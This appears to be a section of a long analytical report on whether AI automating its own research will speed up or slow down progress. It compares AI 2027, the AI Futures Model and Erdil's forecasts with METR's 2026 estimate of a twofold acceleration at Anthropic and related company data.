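Each step is four or five times as hard as the one before, but takes less time because AI's contribution grows even faster. The forecasters were very unsure about the difficulty. Their 80% interval for the 19-year step runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and at those extremes the step would take about two weeks or six years. For the 95-year step, the upper end is a million years. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence therefore extends from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

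Nathan Lambert disputed the five-year estimate for the first step in an exchange with a defender of the scenario. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as a system that a company could use 5% of its compute budget to run at 30 copies for every human research engineer. Such a system could write and run experiments very quickly, but it might still be poor at deciding which ones to run.

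The defender thought people could close the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher in 3 to 10 years, because it seemed smaller than the gap between AlexNet and GPT-4, which took about ten years to close. The defender acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since much of the progress up to GPT-4 came from larger training runs, whereas the estimate assumes a fixed stock of chips.

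Lambert expected the step to take longer because he doubted that recent gains in coding were giving models better scientific intuition. He also thought the estimate was too poorly grounded to support the rest of the forecast. The defender agreed that it was poorly grounded but knew of no better method. He suggested that a superhuman coder would speed up research about threefold rather than fivefold.

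The table shows how these choices affect the time from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, with the speed-up reaching 25 in every case.

| Time people would need unaided | Speed-up starts at 5 | Speed-up starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 5 months |
| 5 years | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10 years | 12 months | 17 months |
| 30 years | 3 years | 4.2 years |

Even 30 years of human work takes only about three or four years in this model, so a longer estimate of the human work does not by itself rule out a fairly quick take-off. Lambert's doubts about the speed-up matter more, because without the speed-up the step would take the full 30 years.

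### What the AI 2027 timelines model left out

The same group's separate model of when superhuman coders would arrive did leave out diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project says the model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research speed, the growth rate of software efficiency would also permanently double.

In the research equation, that happens only if β is 0. Otherwise growth gradually returns to its old rate unless AI's help keeps increasing.

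The group's December 2025 model corrected this. With median settings, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from reducing the effect of early AI help, partly by including diminishing returns and partly by lowering the estimated speed-ups. Revised parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experimental compute each added about a year.

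Critics of the original forecast focused on the shape of its curve. The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4 months and the one after that about 3.6, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

That date does not depend on the starting point, so even a system that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite time horizon in the same 45 months. The original model also treated the 10% as certain, although this number largely determined the result. It then added the effect of AI speeding up research. Applied to the past, its formula for that effect implied that AI research was more than 50% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had himself estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress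 only 3–30% faster.

The forecasters had a reason to expect a curve of this type. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon relative to people must become infinite. But this does not establish when that will happen, or that each doubling should take exactly 10% less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. In a note added in December 2025, the group says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

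Faster growth in time horizons also doesn't necessarily mean that research is getting easier. Going from two-month to four-month tasks may require few new skills, so each equal improvement in AI could lengthen the time horizon by more than the last. The time-horizon curve describes how AI capability relates to test results, while β describes how hard it is to improve AI.

The scenario's date was also not the group's median forecast at publication. Lifland said in the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027 when they started writing but had moved later by publication. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years.

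### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model (December 2025) uses the research equation directly. In this model, research effort depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its research taste, meaning how well it chooses and interprets them.

Automating coding lets a company run more experiments, but with diminishing returns. A hundred times as many coders count as only about ten times as much coding labour. The elasticity of substitution between coding labour and experimental compute is about 0.87, and because this is below 1, compute eventually limits progress. After that, most of the acceleration has to come from better research taste, meaning better judgement about which experiments to run.

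The model assumes that a researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher, and that AI can continue along the same scale. If an AI were twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median, it would get 3.7 × 3.7, or about 14, times as much value from an experiment as the top researcher. A comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* suggests that the best employees at AI companies use compute ten times as well as the median ones. On that estimate, the same AI would use compute a hundred times as well as the best employees. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond any human researcher.

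With Lifland's median settings, β is 0.315, and research taste doubles 0.248 times for every doubling of effective compute. If AI does all the research and neither compute nor coding improves, the growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(0.248−0.315), and each doubling of A takes about 5% longer than the last. Since taste doubles once for about every four doublings of A, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before.

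The counterpart of r here is 0.248 ÷ 0.315, or 0.79. In *AI 2027*'s take-off model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 2. The forecasters best known for predicting an intelligence explosion have therefore moved their median estimate to the slowdown side of the threshold, at least when better taste is the only source of improvement.

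But a small increase in how fast taste improves would reverse this result. Progress would hold steady if taste improved 27% faster with each doubling of effective compute, and would accelerate if taste improved faster than that. The group had no direct measurements of taste, so it estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. *TasteVal*'s later measurements suggested that taste improves faster than the group had estimated.

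The group also ran the model many times with different settings. In 38% of runs, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed faster than the one before, and 17% of runs were at least as fast as the *AI 2027* model. In many of the other 62%, growing compute and better coding still led to superintelligence quickly, while in others the explosion died out until the company obtained more compute. The median run took about five years to go from full automation of coding to superintelligence. With Lifland's settings, this took less than one year in 26% of runs and less than three years in 43%.

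Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a faster take-off than the model predicts. Lifland raised the 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought that companies with abundant AI labour might move to research that needs less compute. These adjustments are judgements about what the model omits, and people who expect a slowdown could point to other omissions, such as Trammell's limits on parallel research. Kokotajlo says he wants to think more about similar limits on how fast sequential work can go.

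The model also lets users choose whether each doubling of the coding time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kokotajlo's settings make later doublings easier, which gives a forecast of full coding automation in 2029. If every doubling is equally hard, the forecast becomes 2034, or 2030 if he also uses the faster growth in time horizons since 2024.

One reader found that changing this setting from 10% easier per doubling to equally hard also lengthened take-off, the period between automated coding and superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer attributed most of the difference to automated coding arriving later. If coding becomes automated around 2040, compute in the model is growing more slowly by then, so it offsets less of the rising difficulty.

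### Other ways to model automated research

According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* instead bases r mainly on how much less compute AI needs to reach the same performance, then raises the estimate to account for new capabilities. The paper converts all improvements into an equivalent number of extra parallel researchers.

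The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit for measuring improvements in judgement. The choice also determines which objections matter most. Trammell's limit on parallel research is a bigger problem for a model based on extra researchers. A model based on taste, however, depends on an ability that researchers have only begun to measure.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a much simpler model and gives a similar date for automation, but doesn't predict an explosion. In the model, software improves very quickly as AI takes over more of the research, but its percentage growth rate declines over time. Most of the 40 sample trajectories reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s. In that case, the growth rate would fall, as the slowdown hypothesis predicts, but AI would still do almost all AI research within about ten years.

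### Forecasts that expect growth to slow

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of returns to software research, argued in 2025 that AI would probably take about 20 years to automate all remote work. He based his forecast on revenue. He estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year, and that NVIDIA's revenue would reach this level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average percentage rate.

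He instead expected the growth rate to fall by about 30% every time revenue doubles. With a 30% fall each time, seven doublings would take 26 years if the first took one year, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate.

Erdil's forecast assumes that each doubling of revenue takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, while *AI 2027* assumes that each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. Both could be correct, because Erdil's assumption applies before AI has automated the economy and the one in *AI 2027* applies after AI has automated research.

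His main precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s. After the dotcom boom, growth slowed about tenfold, and inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000. This is good evidence that an industry's rapid growth can end suddenly, but weaker evidence about research, since revenue also depends on prices, demand and how quickly customers adopt a product.

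Erdil gives separate reasons to doubt a software intelligence explosion. He thinks AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work, that limits on experimental compute and data would hold research back, and that many software improvements work only in large training runs. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months without the stock of compute more than doubling. But he calls these arguments "not very strong", and thinks an explosion would be about as likely as not if they failed.

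He also questions how many AI workers a given stock of chips can support. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but, by his estimate, only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks that require many independent steps. He therefore expects AI that can do all remote work to need at least as much compute as the human brain. He estimates that a brain performs 10^15 calculations per second, in which case all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could have run about 4 million such workers. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI alone assumes that future AI researchers will use about as many tokens as current systems do.

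Erdil still expects explosive growth eventually, once AI has automated much of the economy and can expand the supply of chips and data as well as labour. His long timeline is therefore compatible with a fast take-off later.

Another dispute concerns how fast the research workforce is growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's cognitive labour is growing about 25-fold a year, and compares this with human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the AI figure counts better chips and algorithms as extra labour but the human figure leaves out the better computers and instruments that researchers get.

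The components of the AI figure also depend on one another. If algorithms improved more slowly, investors might spend less on compute, and both would reduce the growth of AI labour. A forecast that extrapolates each trend separately would not account for this. However, the case for a fast take-off requires only that AI labour grow faster than the difficulty of the research it does, which could happen at less than a 25-fold rate.

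### Choosing a comparison

People who expect a slowdown often point to research in other fields, such as drugs, crops and chips, which Thorstad cites. None of these fields had a product that could do most of the field's research.

With Davidson's r of 5.2 for chip research, if chips had supplied all the research effort, in proportion to their performance, each doubling of performance would have taken only about 57% as long as the one before. Research effort in fact grew slowly, so chip progress did not explode even though the returns to that effort were high. The absence of explosions in other fields is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the research workforce grew with the technology.

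The estimated difficulty still depends on the choice of field. With an r of 0.25, like that of the US economy, each doubling would take eight times as long as the last even if machines did all the research. The estimate for computer vision is 1.4, which implies acceleration. Computer vision is closer to the research being forecast, but its data cover only ten years, when people did most of the work and compute was growing.

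Other sciences are a better comparison for AI research if it depends on something that AI cannot supply. A drug company with a million AI scientists would still have to wait for clinical trials. An AI company might similarly have to wait for large training runs or data from human experts. Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree most directly on this point. They agree that experimental compute is a bottleneck, but the AI Futures Project thinks better research taste could produce much more progress from the same experiments.

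### Estimates of how likely acceleration is

Few surveys ask directly about acceleration. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, gave a median of 8%.

These probabilities are not comparable with Lifland's 30% chance that superintelligence will follow automated coding within a year, because his estimate is conditional on automated coding, whenever that happens. Erdil's 10% is for a tenfold acceleration with little extra compute, which is much harder to achieve than a threefold one.

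Some prominent forecasts are only about automation. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. That could happen even if r is below 1 and progress slows afterwards.

The table lists the assumptions that account for most of the disagreement.

| Assumption | Estimate that favours acceleration | Estimate that favours slowdown |
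|---|---|---|
| Returns once AI does the research (r or its nearest equivalent) | About 2 in *AI 2027*, 1.25 in Davidson's model | 0.79 in the AI Futures Model's median case |
| How much better the best researchers are than the median | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| Human work between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher | 3 to 10 years | Much more than 5 years, according to Lambert |
| Value of 100 times as many workers | 100 times as much research if they divide the work perfectly | 10 times as much if λ is 0.5 |
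| Compute needed for each AI worker | About as much as current AI systems use | At least as much as a human brain |
| Response to scarce experimental compute | Better taste gets more from each experiment | Progress stalls until compute and data grow |
| Each doubling of the coding time horizon | 10% easier than the last | As hard as the last, or harder |

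## What the record of 2024 to 2026 shows

AI companies expanded their compute and staff quickly between 2024 and 2026, and their researchers began to use AI agents for much of their work. Under the slowdown hypothesis, AI should improve more and more slowly unless companies add compute and staff fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Under the acceleration hypothesis, it should improve faster and faster even if compute and staff grow at a constant rate. Judging between the two therefore requires data on how fast compute and staff grew and how much of the progress came from AI's own help, as well as on AI capability itself.

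### Steady progress on growing inputs

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The pace has changed little since then. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year.

AI's help with research cannot explain much of the speed-up in 2024. Anthropic did not release Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run code by themselves, until February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity at that time were not clearly above zero. A more likely cause is models trained to reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. So the clearest acceleration in the public record is an example of fast progress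 without a self-amplifying loop.

The ECI score rises by a roughly constant amount each time training compute doubles, so a steady gain in points per year represents steady percentage growth. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the slope works out at about 4.5 points per doubling, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The table shows the results of applying this slope to different growth rates.

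| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | None | 9 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 16 |
| None | 10-fold | 15 |
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 24 |

Two explanations fit the observed 14 to 16 points. Training compute may have grown fourfold a year, close to its long-run rate, while efficiency tripled each year. Or compute may have hardly grown while efficiency rose tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess. Compute and efficiency cannot both have grown at their higher rates unless the ECI doesn't capture some of the improvement.

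Neither history is better evidence for a slowdown than for acceleration. If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, progress is steady but would slow if companies stopped expanding. But someone who expects acceleration would also predict steady progress while AI does only a small part of the research.

METR's time horizons suggest a faster recent trend, but they are harder to interpret. The January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that time horizons at a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every seven months over the longer trend. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months.

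The measurements also get less precise as the tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. The uncertainty range for the first figure extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data. By May 2026, METR considered any reading above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. The measurements therefore became least informative as AI was starting to do a substantial share of the research.

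### A twofold acceleration at one company

The best evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

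According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released.

The best public ECI scores show no such change. This may be partly because Anthropic is not typical. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A company that is catching up can also speed up without the whole field doing so.

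Unreleased models are another part of the explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. However, the internal models are recent, and the estimate is sensitive to how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices.

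METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Most of AI's contribution came from researchers using it as an assistant rather than from AI working on its own.

If compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose Anthropic was previously gaining 16 points a year, 9 from compute and 7 from software, as in the second row of the table. At 1.9 times that rate, it gains about 31 points a year, with 9 still coming from compute. Software's contribution has then roughly tripled, from 7 points to 22. If AI accounts for 80% of the overall increase, software is improving about twice as fast as it would without AI's additional help. This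 is only an illustration, because the growth rates are not Anthropic's own and AECI may have a different slope from the ECI.

METR's result is the strongest evidence so far against the slowdown hypothesis, but there are reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Outsiders cannot examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

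Anthropic's own estimates have been lower, though they have risen. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Mowshowitz gives its later figures as at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR also reviewed the August report and judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

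METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration and found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in the conclusion. A year is also a short time in which to judge whether progress will eventually slow. Cunningham and colleagues mention an obstacle outside the laboratory, local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

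### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can double the pace of research without starting a loop that keeps speeding up on fixed inputs. For that, each improvement in AI must add enough research effort to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, published two months before METR's assessment, tests this by multiplying three quantities:

returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × response of the ECI to algorithmic efficiency

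The loop sustains itself if the product of its three terms is above 1. The paper sets the first term, returns to research (r), at 1 because it estimates that efficiency and effort both tripled each year. It sets the last term at 6.5, the slope that gives 4.5 ECI points per doubling. The middle term must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself.

Following a single ECI point through the loop explains the threshold. Gaining a point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which, with an r of 1, makes further research about 15% harder. A model that scores one point more than its predecessor, as Claude Opus 4.8 did over Opus 4.7, therefore has to add about 15% to research effort to keep the pace steady.

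Nobody has measured how much effort each point adds. As a rough guide, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. Anthropic engineers who answered a survey in 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period.

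They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Labour is also only one input to research. If it makes up a third of the total and can partly replace compute (the Cobb-Douglas case), making people four times as productive raises research effort by about 60%, or 3% a point.

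The threshold is as uncertain as the uplift. The next table, which is not in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, applies their condition to other efficiency growth rates across Ho's 80% interval, with effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Equivalent uplift over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% | 50 times |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12 times |
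| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2 times |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% | 2 times |

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the reported fourfold uplift would be enough for a self-sustaining loop, but a true uplift of twofold would not. The conclusion therefore depends on the rate of efficiency growth and the size of the uplift, and neither is well known.

The verdict also depends on how fast research effort grows. If effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold at tenfold efficiency growth would be about 11%, and the original verdict would hold again. Effort may have grown that fast recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they do not know how much of total research spending it represents.

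An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI added nothing to research over the first eight points and then made it four times as productive over the next eight. The average would still be 9%, but the latest models would be adding 17% a point, above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return to capability has been rising.

Informal polls at Anthropic suggest the same. In October, staff who used its most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company does not necessarily speed up when its individual staff do.

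METR's estimate for the company as a whole is a better test. In the illustration above, AI roughly doubled the pace of software progress. If that pace is proportional to research effort (λ = 1), effort also doubled. Even if this happened over only 16 points, effort rose by an average of 4% to 5% per point. If many agents duplicate one another's work and λ is 0.5, effort had to rise more than fourfold, an average of 9% to 10% per point. Both averages are below 15%. Anthropic could therefore be moving twice as fast and still have a loop that would fade if its staff and compute stopped growing, at least if r is about 1.

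### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how AI is used in its own research. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, which means no AI involvement, to AL5, which means no human involvement. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached this level in 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the research, but it did not work fully autonomously in any of it.

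These figures come from Anthropic itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. Even if the ratings are consistently too high or too low, the index may still track change well. But it measures how staff divide the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 35%.

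Other company figures show how much human supervision slows agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study, published in October 2026, which found that agents had worked more hours than staff since March. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to respond, so making an agent infinitely fast would shorten its session by only about a fifth. One person can, however, keep several agents going at once.

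The share of interactive sessions that people devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The complexity brake argument predicts this kind of rising overhead. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the same study, adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week. According to METR's assessment, which covers much of the same period, progress still sped up. The overhead could limit progress more if the share keeps rising, but a team may also supervise more because it has given its agents larger jobs.

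The volume of code is a poor guide to research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that engineers merge about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but nobody claims that research got eight times faster. *When AI builds itself* also reports a more relevant result: Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on research decisions 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic still sees a gap between executing a task and deciding which problems are worth working on.

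OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reporting that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system saves labour, but people still set its priorities, and more than half of its successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

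Independent evidence on less well-defined research is scarce and less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models now have successors.

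*Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (Ramez Naam, 2026) makes a related case against acceleration. Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though models were improving quickly on other tests. If he is right, AI has been improving mainly at research with a clear target. METR's twofold estimate is compatible with this, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues explain how both could continue. They separate the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting faster at improving training programs, solving mathematics problems and writing code, while its judgement in messier work improved slowly. Naam's evidence would then count against an acceleration in broad abilities but not against one in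 AI research. It would count against both if further progress in algorithms required the kind of open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

### How the forecasts have fared

Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. The scenario's own forecasters, however, had been moving their predicted dates later.

The comparison is loose. *AI 2027* predicted how much AI would speed up research, whereas METR's 1.9 is the change in benchmark progress from all causes. METR's figure also concerns only one company, and its range includes a pace well behind the scenario's. A good match in 2026 is also weak evidence for the scenario's boldest claims, the later speed-ups of 25 times and more, because those depend on AI that can do all of the research.

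Forecasts of little or no acceleration have fared worse. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's upper figure of 1.3 is at the bottom of the range METR now finds plausible for Anthropic. But it is close to the 1.4 METR found across all developers, so his forecast could still prove roughly right for the field.

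Experts have underestimated AI in other ways too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of specialists and superforecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In METR's pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029. That looks low now that threefold is the upper end of METR's range for a single company, but the experts were asked about effective compute, so the new result does not show that they were wrong.

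A forecast could be right about the speed of AI progress in 2026 and still be wrong about the loop. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that AI's contribution will keep growing as it has since late 2025. If agents are working through the improvements within their reach, as in the apple-picking model, their contribution could level off before self-improvement becomes fully autonomous. It could keep growing if each new generation can reach further.

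### Figures that only the companies have

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could feasibly share and that would narrow these disputes. The three gaps they consider most important are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how companies divide their research spending, and how much of the progress comes from AI itself. The table gives their main requests, except for the experiments on labour and compute described earlier.

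| Unknown | What companies could publish |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training, and efficiency at several model sizes |
| Growth of research effort | Total yearly research spending with an index of input prices, and its split between staff, experiments and running AI for research |
| AI's contribution to research | The share of technical advances that AI produced, and controlled trials of how much a more capable model raises productivity |
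| Returns to more spending on agents | Results per dollar for agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems |
| Work that AI still does badly | Open-ended interviews with research staff |
| Money as part of the loop | Revenue over time, spending on data, and how better models change the cost of raising funds |

The second row would be the most useful test of the calibration, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend running AI for research. If that spending is already large, effort has grown faster than threefold a year, r is lower than it looks, and the loop is further from sustaining itself.

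Anthropic has a reason to withhold some of this. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the risks that METR worries about. His objection is stronger for details of methods than for yearly totals of spending and staff, from which a competitor would learn much less. He also said that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress.
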